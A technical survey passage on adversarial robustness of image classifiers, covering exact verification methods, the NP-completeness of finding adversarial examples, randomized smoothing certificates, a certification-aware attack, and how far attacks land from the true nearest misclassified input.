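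The search stops when δ_max is less than 0.001 above the largest radius that Reluplex has proved free of errors. It returns the misclassified input at distance δ_max, which is therefore at most 0.001 farther away than the nearest one.

Every query at least halves the interval, so a search with starting width w and tolerance τ takes at most log₂(w/τ) queries, rounded up. With a tolerance of 0.001, a starting width of 1 takes at most ten. A good attack saves queries by finding a close misclassified input, which narrows the starting interval. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, the attack's average distance was 0.063 under l∞ and 7.551 under l1. Starting intervals of those widths take at most six and thirteen queries, respectively.

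Each l1 query was also harder to solve. Reluplex supported only l∞, so the researchers encoded the l1 distance by writing each absolute value as |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. This added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran 90 searches per norm, one for each of the nine wrong labels on each of ten images. On this network, 38 searches finished under l∞ and only 6 under l1.

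Verification is much harder at radii just below r\*, where the lowest margin in the ball is barely positive and only a nearly exact bound can prove that it is positive. Far below r\*, the margin stays well above zero throughout the ball, so a rough bound is enough. Bisection moves towards the harder radii. Jordan and colleagues add that the standard way of running the search can't reuse the computation from one query in the next.

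### Minimising the distance directly

Tjeng and colleagues instead write the search for the nearest misclassified input as a mixed-integer linear program. A linear program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and a mixed-integer one also requires some variables to be whole numbers.

A network's weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need work. Suppose a neuron has input z and output y, and that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and these constraints:

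y ≥ z  
y ≥ 0  
y ≤ z − l(1 − a)  
y ≤ u·a  
a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the last inequality gives y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0 as well, y = 0, and y ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ z. Since y ≥ z as well, y = z, and y ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining inequality holds because z lies between l and u. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

A single linear constraint encodes misclassification into a particular wrong class by requiring that class's score to be at least the correct class's. To allow any wrong class, the encoding adds a binary variable per class to pick out the highest score. It can leave out any class whose score is always below some other class's.

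The objective depends on the norm. Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed one and j for a pixel:

- **l∞:** add one variable e, require e ≥ x′_j − x_j and e ≥ x_j − x′_j for every pixel, and minimise e.
- **l1:** add one variable e_j per pixel with the same two constraints, and minimise their sum.
- **l2:** minimise the sum of (x′_j − x_j)². This needs no new variables, but the objective is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs.

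None of these objectives adds a binary variable. Under l1, minimising the sum pushes each e_j down until it equals the size of the change to pixel j, so the encoding doesn't need the 784 extra ReLUs.

### The one-neuron network, branch by branch

An attack has already found a misclassified input at distance 1 in the one-neuron network, so the solver only has to search x between −1 and 1. The neuron's input is z = −x − 0.4, which lies between l = −1.4 and u = 0.6. The program minimises |x| subject to 1 − x − 8y ≤ 0 and the ReLU constraints.

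With a = 0, the neuron is off, so y = 0 and x ≥ −0.4. The misclassification constraint becomes 1 − x ≤ 0, so the nearest solution is x = 1, at distance 1.

With a = 1, the neuron is on, so y = −x − 0.4 and x ≤ −0.4. The constraint becomes 4.2 + 7x ≤ 0. The nearest solution is x = −0.6, at distance 0.6.

Every input belongs to one of these branches, and the solver has found the exact minimum in each, so r\* = 0.6. Gradient descent from 0 searched only the branch with the neuron off.

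With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ branches, and solving them all is infeasible even for k = 100. A solver uses branch and bound to skip most of them. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxed program allows every solution the original allowed, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. If the bound for a branch is no smaller than the distance to the closest error found so far, the solver discards the whole branch. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron and splits the branch into an on case and an off case. When no branches are left, the closest error found is the nearest one.

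The first lower bound can be useless. In the example, a = 0.5 lets the neuron output 0.3 at x = 0, although its real output there is 0. The computed margin is then 1 − 8 × 0.3 = −1.4, so the original input counts as misclassified in the relaxed program and the lower bound is 0. A better attack that found an error at −0.62 would let the solver restrict x to the range from −0.62 to 0.62. This gives l = −1.02 and u = 0.22, which raises the lower bound to about 0.286 before any branching.

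### Settling neurons before the search

Tight values of l and u can also remove branches. If u is zero or negative, the neuron is off everywhere in the ball, and the encoding sets y = 0. If l is zero or positive, the neuron is always on, and y = z. Neither case needs a binary variable. In the example, the neuron is off everywhere in the ball for any radius up to 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues compute these limits in stages. They start with interval arithmetic, which is fast, and solve linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undecided. Tight limits matter even for neurons that stay undecided. On one MNIST network, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds when the researchers replaced l and u with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u.

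Their measurements on MNIST with an l∞ radius of 0.1 show how little the total number of neurons says about difficulty:

| Network and training | Neurons | Undecided neurons per image | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear-program bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional, linear-program bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
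| Fully connected, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, semidefinite-program bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

The solver took almost seven times as long on the 500-neuron network as on the one with 48,064 neurons. It could eliminate none of the wrong classes in advance for the smaller network, but eliminated nearly seven of the nine, on average, for the larger one.

Carlini and colleagues were puzzled that, under l∞, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on an adversarially trained network but 38 on the ordinary one, even though the adversarially trained network's errors were farther away. They checked whether fewer neurons switched state between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference. The explanation may instead be how many neurons *could* switch state somewhere in the ball, which correlates with solving time in the table. Tjeng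 and colleagues suspect that training for robustness makes more neurons keep one state throughout the ball.

Changing the network can make it easier to verify. In the 500-neuron network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the second-layer weights to zero. Timeouts fell from 16.5% of images to 3.2%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The results apply to the sparser network, so anyone relying on them has to deploy that one.

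### Working outward region by region

GeoCert explores a ReLU network's linear regions in order of their distance from x, without needing a sequence of radii or binary variables. This order proves that the error it returns is the nearest. The straight line from x to the nearest error crosses only walls between regions that are no farther from x than the error is. GeoCert processes the nearest wall first, so it explores every region along that line before it accepts a more distant class boundary.

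Jordan and colleagues show that neighbouring regions almost always differ in the state of just one neuron. A region can therefore have as many walls as the network has neurons. Finding the distance to each wall takes a linear program under l∞ or a quadratic program under l2. If an attack has already found an error at distance d, GeoCert can also ignore every wall that lies entirely outside the ball of radius d. It can check this using the flat surface that contains the wall, which takes much less computation than solving a program. The number of regions can still grow exponentially, so the method remains slow in the worst case.

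### Why the worst case is hard

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an l∞ ball contains an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier. The theorem extends a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues, the developers of Reluplex, about proving linear properties of such networks.

The problem is in NP because an adversarial example is easy to check by measuring its distance and running the network. Marro and Lombardi show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP by turning 3SAT into a question about a network. A 3SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

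The network has one input per variable, and reads a value above ½ as true and any other value as false. Every coordinate of the original input is ½ and the radius is ½, so the ball contains every possible assignment. ReLUs can carry out the logic because

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

is 0 when z is zero or negative and 1 when z is at least μ. Stored numbers have limited precision, so μ can be small enough that no input lands on the slope in between. With steps like this, an "and" unit outputs 1 when two truth values add up to 2, and an "or" unit outputs 1 when they add up to at least 1. "Not" is simply 1 − z.

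The network returns class 1 if the formula is true, except at the original input, where an extra test makes it return class 0. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. For example, if the formula is (A or B or C) and (not A or not B or not C), and the original input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) is an adversarial example because it stands for true, false, false, which satisfies both clauses.

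A fast exact method for every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The problem stays hard even when the nearest error is right next to the original input. If the formula has a solution, moving each true variable one representable step above ½ and each false one a step below produces an error in this network, so the only difficulty is choosing which way to move each variable.

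Deciding whether a ball contains no adversarial example is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short, easily checked proof that a ball is not robust, but no known kind of proof is comparably short for every robust ball.

Marro and Lombardi point out that they chose the networks in the proof without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice, so none of this shows that trained networks are hard to verify. For the small convolutional network trained with linear-program bounds, Tjeng and colleagues' solver needed no branching on more than 95% of images at radius 0.1. When the same architecture was trained adversarially, the solver needed no branching on the median image but more than 20,000 branches on each of the hardest 1%, so a few inputs take most of the computing time on networks like these.

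An exact solver may not find the exact distance even on a small network. Marro and Lombardi ran Tjeng and colleagues' solver on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and it failed to reach the exact distance for an average of 12% of MNIST inputs and 16% of CIFAR-10 inputs. The study used about 45,000 core-hours.

### What a timeout leaves behind

An unfinished search still gives an interval that contains r\*. Suppose a verifier proves the one-neuron network correct at radius 0.5, finds a counterexample at distance 0.75, and runs out of time at 0.625. The timeout doesn't show whether r\* is above or below 0.625, so r\* is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.75. The verifier could be given more time, or it could be run at 0.55 and 0.7, which are farther from r\* and may be easier.

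A mixed-integer solver also keeps an upper and a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input as it runs. The upper bound is the distance to the closest one found so far, and the lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the open branches. GeoCert's lower bound is the distance to the last wall it took from its queue. Until a solver finds a misclassified input itself, the distance to the one the attack found serves as the upper bound.

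Published averages often leave out this information. After a timeout, Carlini and colleagues recorded the last δ_max, so their averages over all 90 searches mix near-exact distances with upper limits. They also reported the finished searches separately, but those were not a random sample, because Reluplex tended to finish when a misclassified input was close by. On the ordinary network under l∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90. Under l1 the figures were 1.94 and 7.55. Marro and Lombardi left out inputs for which the solver did not reach the exact distance. Comparisons between attacks and exact answers therefore mostly cover the inputs that are easiest to solve.

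### What complete verifiers can handle now

Today's leading verifiers still use branch and bound, but they avoid solving a full linear program for every branch. α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds through the network, tightens them by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent, and splits undecided neurons into on and off cases. Most of this work runs on a graphics processor (GPU). For smaller networks, the tool can still use the mixed-integer encoding, with its own bounds as l and u.

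The one-neuron network shows why splitting makes the method complete. At radius 0.59, plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the margin of 4.2 − 9 × 0.59 = −1.11. This is negative, so it can't rule out an error. Splitting on whether the neuron is off or on makes the margin a straight line in each branch. Its lowest value is 0.41 with the neuron off and 0.07 with it on. Both are positive, so the ball contains no misclassified input.

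Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools seem to be converging on this design. α,β-CROWN won that year too, answering 2,575 questions in the main track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, answered 2,437. In the 2026 contest, according to Ladner and colleagues, a new tool, Vibecheck, came second and PyRAT third. The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU.

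The 2025 problems included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Each question had a time limit of 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems and removed the images that a simpler method could verify, so the remaining questions were harder than average. However, the networks' developers had also trained them with that method, which tends to make a network easier to verify.

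Other architectures are much further from everyday use. The vision transformers in the contest had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They classified roughly 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the questions about them used a radius of just 1/255. The largest image classifier, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allowed changes to only one pixel.

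Each problem in these contests uses a single radius. Measuring r\* requires solving several such problems per image, and the later ones use radii close to r\*, where proofs are hardest.

Another way to save time is to verify several inputs together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the mixed-integer encoding to small groups of balls on which the network does similar computations. Their tool, BaVerLy, analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer and then analyses the group together. If the joint proof fails, the tool separately checks a ball that may contain a misclassified input, then continues with the rest. This was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking balls one by one, and at best it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. Grouping can also slow verification, because it may increase the number of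 undecided neurons, and solving time grows exponentially with that number.

Branching works differently when the attacker can change only a few pixels. Under the l0 norm, the attacker may change only ε pixels, but each can take any allowed value. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides these sets into groups by requiring at least a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a chosen part of the image. One linear bound can cover a whole group, because its worst case comes from picking the pixels that can lower the margin most. If the bound fails, FocusBranch either fixes one more changed pixel or divides the chosen part into smaller overlapping ones. When only one set of ε pixels remains, it uses the mixed-integer encoding.

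Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons, usually with a limit of 1,800 seconds. They left out images with a known adversarial example within the pixel budget. FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the remaining cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. The strongest earlier tool verified 51% at five pixels. The six-pixel results ranged from 55 of 62 images on one MNIST network to 4 of 47 on a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

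Distances under l0 are whole numbers, so a proof and an attack can together determine the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. If FocusBranch proves that changing up to four pixels never causes an error, and an attack causes an error by changing five, then r\* is exactly 5 and no further search is needed.

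## Using certified radii to guide the search

Complete verifiers are too slow for large networks, but randomized smoothing can certify a radius for a network of any size. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the network alone. An attacker can compute a radius at every point they visit and use it to choose the next step.

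### The radius formula

Call the original network the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x, where the noise in each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every point whose l2 distance from x is less than

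R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if the base classifier labels 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so the radius is about 2σ.

The proof is a worst-case argument over all base classifiers with the same p_A at x. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the classifier that loses the most probability of class A is a half-space, which returns class A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another class on the other side. The shift lowers its probability of class A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). Every other base classifier keeps at least this probability, which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

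This argument doesn't depend on the network's structure, so the method works on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct within a radius of 0.5. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. At a radius of 3, σ = 1 worked best, certifying 12% of images and lowering ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. An l2 change of 1 can alter a single pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each.

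### When the radius equals the true distance

From here on, r\* is the distance from x to the nearest input that the *smoothed* classifier gets wrong. If the base classifier is a half-space whose boundary is at distance D, smoothing changes none of its labels, so r\* = D. A noisy copy of x stays on the correct side with probability Φ(D/σ), and the formula gives

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D

The certificate gap is therefore zero, whatever the noise level. No formula based only on p_A and p_B can certify a larger radius, because a half-space classifier with the same probabilities changes class just beyond R. For a particular network, though, R can be much smaller than r\*.

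The one-neuron network, for example, is correct between −0.6 and 1. With σ = 0.5, about 11.5% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall to the left of −0.6 and 2.3% fall to the right of 1. That gives p_A = 0.862 and R = 0.545, while the smoothed classifier first makes an error at −0.599. The formula allows for the worst case, in which all the errors lie on one side and the input shifts towards them. In this network, a shift to the left moves the noise away from the errors on the right. Doubling σ to 1 makes the difference larger, with R = 0.169 and r\* = 0.394.

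Cohen and colleagues also constructed classifiers for which r\* is infinite and R is arbitrarily small. If σ = 1 and the base classifier is wrong only between −0.668 and 0.668, then at x = 0, p_A is 0.504 and R is 0.01. Centring the noise anywhere else puts less of it in that interval, so the smoothed classifier is correct at every input.

### The limit set by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then replaced p_A with a lower confidence bound and p_B with one minus that bound. They set the error level α, the maximum allowed chance that the procedure returns too large a radius, to 0.001. The inequality r_c ≤ r\* therefore holds with high probability, whereas a sound deterministic verifier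 guarantees it.

The best possible outcome is that all n copies receive the same label. Even then, p_A might be slightly below 1, because a class with probability α^(1/n) still wins every one of n draws with probability α. The largest radius that the procedure can return is

σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, however far away the boundary is. Raising this limit to 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million. With σ = 0.1, the one-neuron network's errors are at least six standard deviations from x = 0, so every copy would almost certainly be classified correctly. The certified radius would then be 0.381, although r\* is 0.6.

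Sampling is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the number of samples as a major drawback. Having many classes makes the statistics harder. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that estimating p_A and p_B separately requires dividing α among all the classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. They group the unlikely classes so that α is divided among fewer cases. This gives larger radii, but they found that it does not fully explain the gap between certified and observed robustness.

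The edge of a smoothed ball therefore seldom holds an adversarial example. For it to hold one, the base classifier would have to act like a half-space around x, and the boundary would have to be closer than the ceiling. Even then, the confidence bound leaves the ball slightly too small. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can still make their prediction procedure abstain with a change slightly smaller than R, which can bring the vote close to a tie.

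To see how far errors are from the edge, Cohen and colleagues ran a version of PGD against a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. It found an error within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%, so r\* is at most twice the certified radius for those 53%. The attack found no error within 2R for the other images, so their r\* is unknown.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found a much larger ratio in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*. They ran three attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers and found errors at least 30 times as far away as the certified radii. The attacks used only the predicted label and made at most 2,000 queries, so a weak search could account for much of the factor of 30. The noise levels also differed from those in the 2019 test, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

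### The Certification Aware Attack

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, designed an attack that uses certified radii to decide how far to move. While the current point is still correctly classified, so is everything within its certified radius, and the attacker can skip searching there. Once the point is misclassified, the attacker can move it back towards x by up to its certified radius and it will stay misclassified.

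The attacker in their main experiments knows σ and can compute gradients of the class probabilities. The attacker wants an adversarial example that is close to x and *confident*, meaning that its own certified radius is above zero. An error exactly on the boundary has a radius of zero, and a system that checks radii might flag it. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already measured the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius of the ball around the error that is certified for the wrong class.

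In the first stage, the attack moves in the direction that reduces p_A − p_B fastest. It keeps a list of the balls certified for the original class around the points visited so far. A binary search finds the distance it must move in the chosen direction to leave all of them, and the attack goes 1% to 10% farther. A step shorter than that distance would end at a point already certified for the original class. Leaving the balls doesn't guarantee a misclassification, so the attack may need several steps. Each step has a fixed minimum and maximum length.

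The second stage begins when the smoothed classifier returns a wrong class for the current point. Every point within the certified radius r′ of that point receives the same wrong class, so the attack moves straight towards x, stopping just before it would leave the balls certified for that class. It then certifies the new point and repeats. If the radius is zero, the attack first takes a small step to make the wrong class more likely. The update rule printed in the paper has its sign reversed and would move the point away from x.

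Here is a run on the one-neuron network with σ = 0.5, assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities exactly, uses a 5% allowance in both stages and takes steps of at least 0.1 in the first:

1. At x = 0, the certified radius is 0.545. More of the noise reaches the errors on the left than those on the right, so the attack moves left by 0.545 × 1.05 = 0.572. The label at −0.572 is still correct.
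2. The radius at −0.572 is only 0.027, so the minimum step applies. The attack moves to −0.672, where the label is wrong.
3. The radius for the wrong class is 0.073. Moving back by 95% of this gives −0.603.
4. The next radius is 0.004, and another move back gives −0.599, which matches the nearest error to three decimal places.

From the same starting point, gradient descent on the base network's margin moved right to the error at 1. Smoothing helps because some noisy copies of the input reach the closer error, which affects the gradient of the vote.

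### Why the balls cannot overlap

Suppose x has a certified radius r for the correct class and x′ has a certified radius r′ for a wrong class. The two balls cannot overlap, because the smoothed classifier would have to return both classes at any point they shared. It follows that if two certified balls overlap, their centres must have the same class, which is the form used in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022).

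If x and x′ were less than r + r′ apart, some point on the line between them would lie in both balls. Therefore

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r + r′

In the example, the first error was at distance 0.672, which is more than 0.545 + 0.073 = 0.618. The second stage can therefore never enter the ball certified around x. A confident adversarial example must also lie at least its own radius beyond the edge of that ball.

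The inequality doesn't rule out other errors in the space between the balls, so the attack may not find the nearest one. The first stage follows a gradient and may lead to a distant part of the boundary. The second stage moves along the straight line to x, so, like bisection, it can't correct a bad direction. The attack also stays with the first wrong class it finds, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a closer error may belong to another class.

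### How close the attack came

Cullen and colleagues tested smoothed ResNet-18 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and their own attack, they tried a range of settings and chose the one that found adversarial examples closest to the certified radius while succeeding on more than 90% of images. If no setting did, they chose the one with the most successes. They tried fewer settings for DeepFool and AutoAttack, a package of attacks that works at a fixed radius. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5. "Excess" is the median percentage by which the distance to the adversarial example exceeded the certified radius.

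| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 excess | CIFAR-10 median distance | ImageNet success | ImageNet excess | ImageNet median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification Aware | 91% | 56% | 0.83 | 63% | 127% | 1.14 |
| PGD | 92% | 72% | 0.92 | 82% | 211% | 2.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 432% | 3.13 | 53% | 4,747% | 33.22 |
| AutoAttack | 94% | 493% | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| DeepFool | 88% | 504% | 2.44 | 56% | 654% | 2.89 |

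On CIFAR-10, the new attack and PGD had almost equal success rates, so their distances are fairly easy to compare. The new attack's median distance was about 10% shorter, and it took 0.53 seconds per image, against 2.17 for PGD. On ImageNet the time fell from 51 seconds to 4.5, but the distances are harder to compare. The medians cover only successful attacks, and PGD succeeded on many more images, which may include some whose nearest misclassified inputs are far away. If we counted every failure as an infinite distance, the median over all images would be the 79th percentile of the new attack's successful distances and the 61st percentile of PGD's. The gap between those two distances could be much smaller than the gap between the medians in the table.

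The choice of baselines also favoured the new attack. AutoAttack looks for any error inside a given ball and does not minimise its distance from x. The PGD in this test kept pixels in their valid range but had no stage that moved an error back towards x. Carlini-Wagner does minimise distance, but it depends on a penalty constant c that its designers tuned separately for each image. This test used one of seven fixed values of c for a whole set of images, which probably explains the attack's median of 33.22 on ImageNet. The comparison left out DDN, FMN, FAB and the Brendel-Bethge attack, all of which search for the smallest change and existed by 2021.

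Small certificates make the method less useful. Cullen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on a larger network trained with MACER, a method meant to increase certified radii, but the radii were about a tenth as large as on the first network. At σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 77% of images with a median excess of 2,875%, while PGD succeeded on 95% with a median excess of 2,294%. The new attack's median distance was still shorter (1.09 against 1.73), but the two medians again cover different images. The attack distances had changed little from the first network, so most of the rise in the excess came from the smaller certificates.

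The idea also works with certificates that need no sampling. On a small MNIST network certified by interval arithmetic, the attack again did better than PGD, although neither attack was fully tuned.

### Should operators publish certificates?

The attack does not invalidate any certificate, since all the errors it finds are outside the certified ball around x. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that operators treat both the radii and the class probabilities as highly confidential and release only the predicted label. Hiding the radius alone would achieve little, because anyone who has the probabilities and σ can calculate it. The attack still did better than competing attacks when the attacker had only an estimate of σ. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that a published certificate gives attackers an advantage they would not have against an uncertified model,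 because they learn from it where errors cannot be.

However, the 2024 experiments don't test this recommendation. Both PGD and the new attack had access to gradients of the smoothed classifier's probabilities, and an attacker with that access can calculate the radii without the operator's help. The experiments therefore measure how much attackers gain by using radii, but not how much they would lose if operators withheld them. Cullen and colleagues expect secrecy to make attacks harder, since the attacker would have to build a substitute model, but they leave its effectiveness to future work. Attackers may also be able to make their own certificates. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to find noise distributions around an input for which the model's answer is consistently wrong.

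The main argument for releasing certificates is that people need them to decide whether to rely on a prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to certify each input as it arrives, accept the prediction if the radius is large enough and abstain otherwise. Suppose an attacker can change an input by less than r, and the system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least r. If the system accepts an altered input, the clean input lies inside the certified ball around it, so the attack has not changed the predicted label.

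Confident adversarial examples don't defeat this rule. The certified radius around such an example is never larger than its distance from x, so an attacker who must stay closer than r can't produce one that the system accepts. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean input and the whole model, but not the random noise the system will draw. Under that assumption, the protection doesn't depend on keeping radii secret. An operator who still worries about helping attackers could report only whether the radius exceeds r, which is all the rule uses.

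Computation has been a bigger obstacle to using certificates this way, since each one takes about 2,000 runs of the model in the setting Zargarbashi and colleagues study. They replace the certificate with a test that needs fewer runs, which they calibrate on a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, the test accepted 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and needed 51 runs per image, including 50 to choose the label. The guarantee is weaker. On average, the system accepts a prediction that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of inputs, but there is no guarantee for any particular input.

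Another reason for openness is that outsiders can find flaws in the certifier. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that a published certifier accepted any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius. They confirmed that an attacker with access to the model could find such inputs by gradient descent. Finding a flaw like this requires the certifier's code but not the radii of users' inputs, so an operator can publish the code and the certified accuracy on a test set while keeping those radii private.

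## How far attacks land from the true nearest misclassified input

The excess percentages for attacks on smoothed classifiers compare an attack's distance with a certified radius, so they combine the search gap with the certificate gap. On small networks, an exact solver can find r\*, the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so researchers can measure each gap separately.

### One attack against exact distances

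Carlini and colleagues compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with Reluplex on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, and on an adversarially trained version of it. Each row of the table covers ten images with nine wrong labels each. "Reduction" is the average percentage by which Reluplex shortened the distance found by the attack.

| Network and norm | Searches finished (of 90) | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Reduction, finished searches | Reduction, all 90 |
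|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, l∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The two mean distances cover only the finished searches. If the exact distance is 11.6% shorter than the attack's, the attack went about 13% too far, because 1/(1 − 0.116) is about 1.13. The six finished l1 searches on the ordinary network are too few to estimate the average reliably. In those six, the mean distance fell by only 11% while the individual reductions averaged 35%, so the largest relative errors came at short distances.

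In many individual searches, the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the distance the attack found, so the attack's distance was 43% or 67% too large. The one-neuron network shows the larger error, since the attack returns 1 and r\* is 0.6.

When the attack had a large error for one wrong label, it often had large errors for other wrong labels on the same image too. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact l∞ distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's, so the attack's distances were roughly 27% to 89% too long.

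This clustering matters because r\* is the smallest of the nine exact distances for an image, and d is the smallest of the nine that the attack found. Suppose the nearest error has label 4 and the attack overshoots badly when aiming at 4. It may still find an error with label 7 that is almost as close, which would keep d near r\*. This is less likely if the attack overshoots for most labels on the same image.

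The attack was more accurate for comparing the two networks than for measuring distances on either one. On the 35 l∞ searches that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the attack's mean distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of about 4.3, and the exact mean from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The attack overshot by a similar percentage on both networks, so its errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. In 7 of the 35 searches, however, adversarial training brought the nearest misclassified input closer, by an average of 12.8%.

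### Seven attacks together

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison and released the results as a dataset called UG100. It covers 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, with distances measured in l∞. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with pruning and an extra penalty on the ReLUs. They ran seven attacks on every image and used the mixed-integer solver to get the exact distances.

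The table shows how much farther away each attack's misclassified input was than the nearest one, as a percentage averaged over the nine networks for each dataset. The R² columns measure how well a straight line fits the relationship between the attack's distances and the exact ones.

| Attack | MNIST, too far by | MNIST R² | CIFAR-10, too far by | CIFAR-10 R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (close to PGD) | 10.9% | 0.966 | 20.0% | 0.934 |
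| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
| Closest result from all seven | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

Taking the closest result from the pool cut the error to less than half that of the best single attack, because the attacks fail on different images. An attack's average is a poor predictor of its value in the pool. On MNIST, removing Brendel-Bethge raised the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did, although PGD and the basic iterative method had much better averages. On CIFAR-10, its average distance was about six times too large, but it came within 1/255 of the exact distance on 43% of images.

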